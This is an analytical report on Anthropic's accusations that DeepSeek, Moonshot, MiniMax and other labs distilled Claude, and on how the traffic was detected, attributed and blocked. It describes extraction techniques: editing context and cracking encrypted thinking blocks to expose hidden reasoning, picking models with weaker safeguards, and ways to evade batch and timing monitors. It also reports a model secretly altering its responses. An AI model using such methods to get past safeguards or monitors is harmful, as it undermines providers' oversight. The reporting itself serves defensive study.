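MiniMax's own figures show that the difference is large. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems, M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per problem and took 22.8 minutes. At its top speed of 100 tokens a second, it could have written at most about 137,000 tokens in that time. Nearly all the rest must have been text it read, much of it probably the same conversation read again.

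Anthropic did not say how many requests each of MiniMax's tasks on Claude took. If they also took 50 each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks, which could still be a large training set.

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compared this with the 20 billion tokens used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. His estimate would be much too high if most of those tokens were context repeated from one exchange to the next. If every exchange were one step in a 50-step task, the distinct text would come to only about 6 to 16 billion tokens.

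The value of an exchange also depends on how the lab uses it. A lab can reuse a good programming task many times but may discard a failed answer immediately. DeepSeek's 1% share could therefore understate the value of its material, although Lambert thought that 150,000 samples were "only scratching the surface" even as an experiment. He later said that typical datasets for supervised fine-tuning contain around a million prompts.

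Some of the exchanges Anthropic counts also add no new material. In September it attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, and said most of them were used to clean up answers Zhipu had already collected. The counts alone do not show how much any of this could have improved the labs' models.

### The counts in September 2026

Anthropic published much larger numbers in its September report, but for periods of very different lengths. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days of those months.

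| Lab | February report, period not given | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | – |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
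| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

Moonshot's total was nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic did not explain why it counted only 14 days for DeepSeek. If it chose an unusually busy period, DeepSeek's daily rate for the whole summer would be lower.

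DeepSeek's September count is about 80 times its February count. Part of the increase may come from requests that DeepSeek allegedly forwarded from customers using coding tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's aims also changed. In February, Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer. By July, it said, DeepSeek was extracting the reasoning traces of Opus models.

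Better detection could also have raised the numbers. Anthropic says it strengthened its distillation detection earlier in 2026, so it may have found traffic in the summer that it would have missed in the winter. Without knowing how long the February campaigns lasted, nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much of the growth was real.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about nine times the February total for all three labs. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long, agentic tasks, and used it for supervised fine-tuning of its Qwen models. Anthropic had attributed similar targets to Moonshot and MiniMax.

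No outside count exists to compare with Anthropic's. The NSA, CISA and FBI refer only to "millions of exchanges/requests" by six Chinese companies since late 2024, across the models of several American developers. China's commerce ministry says the US government's charge of industrial-scale distillation has no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

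## How Anthropic detected and attributed the campaigns

To accuse a company of distilling Claude, Anthropic had to establish that the traffic was distillation rather than ordinary use, and identify the organisation behind it, which is called attribution. These need different evidence. Thousands of similar prompts from many accounts may show that somebody is collecting training data, but not who. A connection traced to a lab's office would identify the user but wouldn't establish distillation, because the lab's engineers might only be getting help with their code.

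### Prompts that look ordinary one at a time

Anthropic published an approximate version of the prompt, which begins, "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge." An employee of a bank or a hospital could send the same prompt to analyze a spreadsheet, so the wording doesn't show what the sender will do with the answer.

Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Suppose 300 accounts sent 30,000 variations. Each account would have sent only about 100, which is unremarkable for someone who analyses data for a living. The pattern appears only when someone compares the accounts and notices that 300 seemingly unrelated users wrote nearly the same instructions.

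Anthropic describes a distillation campaign as a huge volume of requests in a few areas, with highly repetitive structure and content that is valuable for training. All of these features can have innocent causes. For example, a company that sells a data-analysis tool built on Claude may send a large number of similar requests, each beginning with the same instructions. But that company has no obvious reason to spread its requests over hundreds of accounts in different names, so links between supposedly separate accounts are better evidence of distillation than the prompts alone.

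Anthropic reported links between accounts most clearly for DeepSeek, whose accounts showed synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. If one card pays for many accounts in different names, they probably don't belong to independent customers. Anthropic thought the coordinated timing suggested load balancing, in which a program divides requests among accounts to get more done at once and to keep working if one account fails. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as a single operation.

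Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the exchanges took place over weeks to months, which is too vague to calculate a daily rate.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic into categories. Some are designed to detect prompts meant to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. These can catch a suspicious request by its content, though a teacher preparing worked solutions might ask for something similar.

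### The problem of false alarms

Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose that Anthropic has one million accounts and 100 of them are distilling. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

true flags = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false flags = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts, or about 8%, are distilling. If Anthropic banned every flagged account, it would cut off about eleven innocent customers for every distiller.

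Pooling evidence across accounts can solve much of this problem. Suppose the 100 distilling accounts all share a payment method. The detector flags about 90 of them, whereas in an ordinary group of 100 accounts it would flag 0.1 on average. An investigator who finds 90 flags in one group can be almost certain that they did not occur by chance, and can also examine the ten accounts that the detector missed.

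This reasoning assumes that false alarms are independent. If 100 students use Claude for the same assignment and the detector wrongly flags one of them as a distiller, it will probably flag the rest too. Pooling removes random errors, but it can make an error with a common cause look more convincing.

Anthropic published no error rates with its accusation. By October 2026 it was reporting a false-positive rate below 0.1% for classifiers that had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). The share of flagged accounts that are actually distilling also depends on how common distillation is. If 24,000 of a million accounts were distilling, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would produce 21,600 true flags and about 980 false ones, so about 96% of the flagged accounts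 would be distilling. It also matters whether the rate applies to accounts or to requests. At 0.1% per request, an innocent customer who sent 5,000 requests would set off five false alarms on average.

### Research on detecting distillation from traffic

Anthropic has not explained how its detectors work, but outside researchers have tested the idea of judging many queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, converted each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of normal ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

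MMD² = (average similarity within the incoming batch) + (average similarity within the normal batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

Suppose normal queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other. A second normal batch would score 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. Distillation prompts might have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and only 0.25 to normal queries, which gives a score of 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compared normal batches with each other and chose a score that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded, so the method needs no examples of distillation.

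In their tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries. It caught 93.7% of batches when a tenth of the queries came from the attacker, and 59% when a twentieth did. But the attackers' queries were mostly encyclopaedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, and most of the normal ones came from standard research datasets, which are more predictable than real customers' queries.

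Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the same test on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks but gave them in 11.6%. The topics people ask about change from week to week, and people uninvolved in distillation often act alike. For example, a homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems.

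Khilar then built monitors that find groups of accounts with similar queries and compare them with groups of ordinary users from earlier weeks. The simulated campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. Monitors that examined one account at a time detected it in at most 1% of weeks. The best monitors that pooled accounts detected campaigns built from a set of maths problems in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of the campaign's prompts were ordinary ones, included as a disguise, one monitor still detected it in 50 to 96% of weeks, depending on the test.

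These results support Anthropic's general claim that a campaign can be visible across accounts even when no single account looks unusual. They also show that such a detector could raise false alarms. When Khilar had three or ten accounts run a standard maths test through the model, as a company might do to compare products, one monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. The monitor had detected accounts working on the same narrow topic, whatever their purpose. This matters for MiniMax because some of its traffic may have come from testing its own model against Claude.

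Detection is also harder when a campaign's accounts are a small share of those under observation. In the successful tests, the share was 14 to 50%. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms, and in the base-rate example above the share is 0.01%. A provider in that position needs another way to narrow the search, such as payment records. If it has already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, the similarity of their queries can help it find the rest. In Khilar's tests, this method recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign's accounts, although it was given the number of accounts to find and used ideal thresholds.

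Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. These requests may be impossible to detect from their content, because real people wrote them for their own purposes and the wording might be no different from that of other users' requests.

The timing of requests could still help. In the paper on dispatchers, the programs that decide which account sends the next request, Khilar measured how the number of busy accounts changes over time:

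R = (variance of the total number busy) / (sum of the variances for each account)

If forty accounts are each busy a fifth of the time, the variance for one account is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the forty variances add up to 6.4. If forty unrelated people use the accounts, the total number busy also has a variance of 6.4, so R is 1. If instead eight copies of a program share the accounts, and each copy starts a new request the moment its last one ends, exactly eight accounts are always busy. R is then 0 because the total never varies.

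Accounts under common control may take turns instead of all acting at once. Anthropic described DeepSeek's traffic as "synchronized", which could fit either pattern, and published no timestamps that would show which one occurred.

Khilar simulated a campaign and started with a fifth of its accounts. Within 20 minutes, for several kinds of dispatcher, timing alone ranked a randomly chosen account from the rest of the campaign above a randomly chosen outside account at least 92% of the time. But a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts produced the same kind of pattern, so timing can show that accounts share software but not what the software is for. A distiller can also avoid this detection by giving each copy of its program a separate account, though this may slow the work.

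### The evidence against each lab

Anthropic said it attributed each of the three campaigns with "high confidence". It cited IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and request metadata, which is information about a request other than its text, such as when it was sent and what software sent it. Anthropic also cited "infrastructure indicators" without defining them. In security work, the term usually covers things like servers and domain names.

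IP addresses can link accounts to each other. In one of the biology cases in its September report, Anthropic traced a reseller account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. But such a match identifies the reseller's network, not its customers. To identify a lab among those customers, Anthropic would need identifying information that the proxy had not removed, which may be why it cites metadata in all three distillation campaigns.

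Anthropic says it used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the lab, though it did not name them or say how many there were. If the tracing is right, it is strong evidence that DeepSeek's staff were using Claude. The tracing alone would not show that the company organised a campaign, since researchers might use Claude for their own work, but the shared payments and repeated grading tasks make that explanation less likely.

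For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The strength of this evidence depends on what matched. A name alone would be weak evidence because many people may share it, but an unusual username that a Moonshot executive also uses on a public coding site would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. Someone else could have copied details from a public profile, and Anthropic says that proxy services open accounts under false identities. Still, someone trying to avoid detection would have little reason to pose as a senior employee of a Chinese AI lab.

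For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure indicators, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. The timing adds little because MiniMax was releasing a model about every two months, and a campaign that lasted several weeks would probably have come shortly before a launch whoever was behind it. A forecast of the release date or the new model's capabilities would have been better evidence, but Anthropic did not say that it had made one.

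Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It did not name the partners or say which labs they had recognised. Their corroboration would be strongest if they had identified a lab from their own records before hearing from Anthropic. If they had searched their records for addresses that Anthropic gave them, they could confirm that the traffic existed but might repeat any mistake about who had sent it. Either is possible, because Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers.

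One other company, OpenAI, made a public accusation. In a memo of 12 February, it alleged that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers and masking techniques to get around OpenAI's regional restrictions, Fox News reported. The allegation concerns a different company's systems, so it supports the case against DeepSeek, though OpenAI is also a competitor. It does not support the attribution to Moonshot or MiniMax.

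Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns, although the proxy services operate openly in China. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named all three labs and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government coordinated the campaigns.

### Shared proxy networks and misattribution

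Several organisations can use the same proxy network, so Anthropic could correctly identify one of the network's customers and still attribute too much traffic to that customer. Suppose a pool of accounts carries 700,000 requests from one lab and 300,000 from another. If Anthropic finds evidence of the first lab and assigns it the whole pool, the count for that lab is 43% too high and the second lab goes undetected.

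This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic later found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba. In February, Anthropic did not explain whether it had attributed individual requests or whole accounts.

DeepSeek's total is the most sensitive to such an error because it is the smallest. An error affecting about 1.2% of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be as large as DeepSeek's count of 150,000. The researchers' metadata could still show that DeepSeek had used Claude, but the number of exchanges would be unreliable.

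Anthropic can separate customers in a shared pool if their requests carry different marks. According to its September report, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. An investigator could use that instruction to pick out Alibaba's requests from others in the same account. For Zhipu, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that had passed through one part of the lab's system for processing reasoning traces. It could hardly have reached that figure without sorting individual requests. This shows that Anthropic could sort requests by the summer, but not whether it did so for the February counts.

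According to the same report, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. This makes it easier to act against a whole campaign at once, but a mistaken attribution would do more harm because it would affect every account in the group.

A completely false accusation seems less likely than a wrong count. Anthropic could have named a lab that had never used Claude only if it misread the metadata or was deceived by someone who planted it. The identifying evidence was different for each of the three labs, so Anthropic would have had to make that mistake more than once for the whole accusation to be false. But outsiders cannot rule out an error about a particular lab.

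### What outsiders can check

At the end of its February post, Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. It published mostly its conclusions and the kinds of evidence behind them, without the IP addresses, metadata or payment records themselves. It also did not say what other explanations for the traffic it had considered.

In September, Anthropic published more detail about some other kinds of misuse. For the network of fake dating apps, it listed web domains, a network address and app package names, which other investigators can look up and search for in their own records. It gave no such list for the distillation campaigns.

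Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this. A lab that knew which metadata had identified it could remove that metadata next time, and publishing researchers' names could expose them to harassment. Anthropic could avoid both problems by letting an independent auditor inspect the records in confidence. The company told Fox News that it had shared its findings with US government bodies and industry partners, so some outsiders may know more than the public.

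Without those records, outsiders can compare the claimed timing with model release dates, or buy access from a proxy service to confirm that it sells Claude in China. These checks can make the account more or less plausible, but they can't show that MiniMax sent a particular request or that anyone used the answer for training.

### Looking for traces in the student model

Another approach is to examine the model that a lab allegedly distilled from another. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that requires the student's weights (its trained parameters) but not the teacher's weights or the training data. That suits this case, because outsiders can download the three labs' open-weight models but not Claude. The test scores the student to decide whether it was distilled. The paper also considers a version that picks the most likely teacher from a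 list, but because this version must pick one, it would name the wrong model if the real teacher weren't listed.

*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes a method that requires only the ability to query the teacher and the suspected student. The method looks for signs of distillation in "experts", the parts of some large models that specialise in different inputs. The paper defines a distilled student as one trained to minimise some measure of its difference from the teacher. A model that learned from Claude's grades, as DeepSeek's allegedly did, might not meet that definition because it was not trained to match Claude's own answers.

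Such tests have an important advantage over Anthropic's evidence because anyone with the models could repeat them, but they address a different part of the accusation. A positive result would suggest that a model had learned from Claude. It would not show whether the developer had used fraudulent accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller, or collected web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers. A negative result would not clear a lab of opening the accounts, because the lab might have gathered the exchanges and then trained on few of them.

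## How Anthropic tried to stop the extraction

In February, Anthropic said it would improve its detection of such campaigns, share technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, and verify some kinds of customers more strictly. It also said it would make Claude's outputs less useful for training "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

Much of what Anthropic has built since then protects Claude's reasoning traces rather than its answers. Anthropic has to deliver the answers customers pay for, but it can withhold the reasoning behind them.

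### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic tries to ban all of an organisation's accounts together, so that the lab loses its spare accounts too. By October 2026, Anthropic had acted against some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. Speed matters because a lab keeps whatever it collected before the ban. At one request a second, an account could collect 7,200 exchanges in two hours.

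Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts. By September, it could also require identification from users who showed signs of reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country such as China, and it banned accounts that failed the check. A reseller might still pass the checks by paying real people to verify accounts.

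These checks do not help when someone steals a legitimate company's API key. On 5 November Anthropic released a test version of a setting that lets a company list the internet addresses allowed to use its account, which limits where a stolen key works. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) also describe an option, available since 20 October, for legitimate resellers to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for. Anthropic can then ban one customer without cutting off the whole reseller. A proxy service that wants to hide its customers has no reason to use this option.

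### Sharing indicators between companies

A distiller can switch to another company's model if one company blocks it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then used another US lab's leading model to solve hacking challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they thought the models had weaker safeguards.

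The other lab could have seen the solutions in its own traffic, and Anthropic could have seen the grading in its traffic. Either half alone might look like ordinary security work, so shared indicators could expose this kind of campaign. Anthropic did not name the other lab or say whether shared information had led it to ban anyone.

### Summaries in place of full reasoning

By September, customers received a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace. A student model trained on summaries learns the main steps but misses much of the detail.

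Anthropic measured the difference using Opus 4.8 as the teacher. Wallstreetcn reported that a student model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much the summaries helped depends on the student's score before distillation, which Wallstreetcn does not give. Summaries would have removed 56% of the gain from distillation if that score was 65%, but only 28% if it was 50%.

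Claude still needs its full reasoning to continue a long task. The API therefore gives the customer an encrypted copy, called a thinking block, to send back with the next request. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek both found ways to recover the hidden text, and that one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

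### Preserved thinking

The API usually keeps no memory of a conversation, so with each request the customer's software sends back the earlier messages, thinking blocks, tool list and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The customer can edit any of the readable parts before sending them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers commonly used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

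Preserved thinking ties each thinking block to the text that came before it. If the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message has changed, the API returns an error. A customer can instead have the API drop the reasoning, and Claude then answers without it.

Anthropic also restricted where the blocks work. Older models, which may have weaker safeguards, cannot read reasoning from Fable 5.1, Anthropic told developers. On some models, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller therefore can't move its saved conversations to a new account and extract the reasoning there. A lab that buys transcripts can't extract the reasoning in its own account either, though it can still read and train on the answers.

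| Model | Release in 2026 | Accounts that cannot edit the context | Reasoning tied to one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | by 10 September | created from 31 August | no |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | created from 31 August | no |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | created from 31 August | yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | created from 31 August | yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | all | yes |

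Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. Older accounts could still edit the context on the first four models, which would make an old account, or a key stolen from one, more valuable to a distiller. Earlier models such as Opus 4.6 do not have the check.

### Classifiers and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic also uses classifiers to block requests that try to extract reasoning. It strengthened them when it launched Fable 5, shortly before 11 June 2026. By October, a two-stage version covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. In a typical two-stage design, a quick check screens all requests and a more careful one examines those it flags, so an ordinary request is blocked only if both checks get it wrong. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which Wallstreetcn says is close to that of its safeguards against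 bioweapons development.

Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September it also resumed charging for some requests that it refuses before Claude has written anything, including attempts to extract reasoning. A lab testing thousands of techniques would now have to pay for its failed attempts, unless it used a stolen key, in which case the key's owner would be billed.

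### The results reported in October

Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted Anthropic as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction.

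The October figure covers only reasoning tokens, which is narrower than "data harvested" suggests because it leaves out finished code, tool calls and grades. A lab could lose 99% of the reasoning it had been extracting and still collect as many answers as before, so the figure doesn't show whether labs have collected less code or stopped using Claude as a grader.

Wallstreetcn's account gives no dates for the periods compared. The newest safeguards had not been running long, since Opus 5.5 came out less than three weeks before the announcement. Distillers had already found ways around the summaries, and they may need more time to get past preserved thinking. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so a new technique that escaped detection would make the defences look more effective than they were.

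The defences on Anthropic's most restricted models have been tested less. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

### What the defences cost

Preserved thinking breaks some legitimate software. Programs that run long tasks often replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert reminders into earlier messages, or add tools partway through. These changes can cause errors on the affected models. Anthropic offers alternatives, some still in testing, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them.

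Until they do, they can let the API drop the reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase how much text Claude produces. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so if a task went from 50,000 output tokens to 75,000, its output would cost $1.50 instead of $1.00.

The classifiers can also block people with good reasons to ask about Claude's reasoning. A bank might tell Claude to keep a running log of its reasoning so that auditors can see why it flagged a payment. Anthropic warns developers that such wording can trigger a refusal, even when it appears only in a tool's description. It advises them to ask instead for a short explanation or the supporting evidence. It recommends no alternative model for these refusals. The customer also pays for the refused request. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a refused request containing 100,000 tokens would cost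 40 cents.

Anthropic also had to apologise for a safeguard that users could not see. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 had been altering its responses to suspected distillation requests without notice, and that researchers objected because this could distort their evaluations. Anthropic promised to send such requests visibly to Opus 4.8 instead. WinBuzzer noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve.

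The safeguard may have had a different purpose, though. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Simon Willison quoted the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards. According to the card, users could see the measures against distillation, and the hidden measures limited Claude's help with building advanced language models.

Anthropic also loses revenue when it blocks distillers, because they are paying customers unless they use stolen keys or cards. It said in October that it had given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if they were all input and $20 million if they were all output. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's filing for its stock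 market listing that 5 to 7% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so distillation's share must be smaller.

### Research on answers that are harder to learn from

A provider could also leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. In simplified form, the new probability of token k is

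p_new(k) ∝ p_teacher(k) · exp(λ · Δ(k))

Here Δ(k) estimates how much worse a student would become at a chosen task, such as mathematics, after training on that token. The provider does not know which student a distiller is using, so it estimates this with its own small model. λ sets how much weight this harm gets relative to the teacher's normal token probabilities. At λ = 0 the teacher writes as usual.

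Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, their new probabilities are about 0.43 and 0.57, so the teacher now produces the second token more often than the first. This does no harm if the two tokens are "so" and "therefore", but it could spoil a calculation if they are digits. A higher λ gives more protection but lowers the quality of the text for every customer who receives it, including those who aren't distilling. The three layers of defence that Wallstreetcn describes do not include this method.

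Cruder changes seem to protect less. In experiments with small open-weight models, rewording the teacher's answers barely weakened the student. Removing the reasoning hurt the student's mathematics much more but didn't affect its ability to write short programs. Anthropic's test used longer programming problems, and the student did somewhat worse on those when trained only on summaries.

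## How much the exchanges could have improved the labs' models

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that the three labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". This claim covers more than the 16 million exchanges with Claude, because "American models" would also include those of OpenAI and Google. Estimating what the labs could have gained from Claude therefore tests only part of the claim.

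### The exchanges in tokens

Counting tokens gives a rough idea of how much training material the labs had. In English, 1,000 tokens come to about 750 words. Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. A range of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, for the request and response together, would cover both a question answered with a few pages of reasoning and a step in a programming job that includes several files. For DeepSeek this gives:

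150,000 × 2,000 = 0.3 billion tokens

150,000 × 10,000 = 1.5 billion tokens

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in January 2025 to distil its own R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these were around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total.

| Lab | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 to 10,000 each | Size relative to the R1 set |
|---|---|---|---|
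| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 to 1.5 billion | 8 to 38% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 to 34 billion | 1.7 to 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 to 130 billion | 6.5 to 33 times |

The figures for Moonshot and MiniMax may be much too high, because each request in an agentic task repeats the earlier conversation. If all of MiniMax's exchanges came from 50-step tasks, they would contain only 1 to 5 billion tokens of distinct text, about the size of the R1 set.

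But 10,000 tokens may also be too low for a programming step. MiniMax's M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens per problem on SWE-bench Verified. If each problem took 50 requests, a finished record would be about 138,000 tokens long, and 260,000 such records would total 36 billion tokens. So MiniMax may have collected anything from a quarter of the R1 set to about thirty times as much.

DeepSeek had also curated its 800,000 samples, whereas Anthropic's counts are of raw traffic.

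### Experiments on what a student learns

The R1 set made small models much better at mathematics and science, though the smaller students fell further short of R1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. Epoch AI lists 72.6% for the student with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% for the one with 7 billion and 28.9% for the one with 1.5 billion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same students scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%.

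Epoch AI also estimated how much more pretraining the student models would have needed to do as well without R1. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.) They would have needed several times as much to match their results on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH, a set of competition problems. This difference suggests that a lab could gain a great deal in one subject and much less overall.

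In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared it with a model trained on the answers alone.

| Test | Before training | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.76% | 3.43% | 53.57% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.01% | 11.25% | 16.33% |

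On GSM8K, almost all of the gain depended on the reasoning, but on MATH the answers alone produced two-thirds of the gain. The starting scores are so low that the untrained student model may often have failed to set out an answer at all, so some of the improvement could come from learning to use arithmetic skills it already had. Allouah and colleagues also warn providers not to assume that summaries of reasoning are enough to prevent distillation, because students learned from those too.

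*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used long agentic tasks, which are closer to what Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted. During training, the student model could ask a stronger model for advice but saw only its text. The researchers then tested the student without the adviser, and repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed.

| Training method | Score without the adviser |
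|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with advice, but no distillation | 47.5 |
| Distillation from the student's own unaided successes | 52.1 |
| Imitation of responses produced with advice | 55.4 |
| Full method, which uses the advice to score the student's own attempts | 59.8 |

Plain imitation, which needs only saved text, added 7.9 points. Scoring the student model's own attempts added another 4.4. But the student also gained 4.6 points by learning from its own successes, without any stronger model.

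In its September report, Anthropic said its own research had found "significant uplift" from distillation in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns described in that report. It gave no figures and did not describe the method. Those campaigns ranged from Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges to Alibaba's 151 million, so the research could still have used many more than the 150,000 Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

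### The case for a large effect

*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calling distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. It also cites the Brookings Institution, which says distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs approach American performance with far less computing power. But the article concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign helped.

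The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their September advisory, writing that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They based this on the scale of the collection since 2024. That scale shows that the labs thought the material was worth having, but it doesn't show how much their models improved.

The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it distilled, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If they are right, part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from work that American companies paid for.

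Distillation could help labs most when they are short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It guesses, without much confidence, that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing. If the saving were fourfold, a lab with a tenth of a rival's computing power could do as well as one with 40% that didn't distill, which would be a large benefit but would still leave it behind the rival.

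Nathan Lambert, who is sceptical of the strongest claims, wrote on Interconnects that Chinese labs may have money they can't spend on chips because supply is limited. Paying for Claude's answers, he argued, in effect lets them use someone else's chips. He thought the amount of data that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

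Good tasks are scarce too. Lambert says in his later post that finding prompts is often the hardest part of building a dataset today, especially prompts that come with an environment for reinforcement learning. A lab that had Claude write such tasks could use them long after it lost access. In the September report, for example, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement learning environments, and that Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests.

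Distillation may also improve a lab's later models. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it saves development effort and gives a lab a better starting point for its next system, since AI now helps with AI research. Comparing one student model with its teacher would not measure this later benefit.

### The case for a small effect

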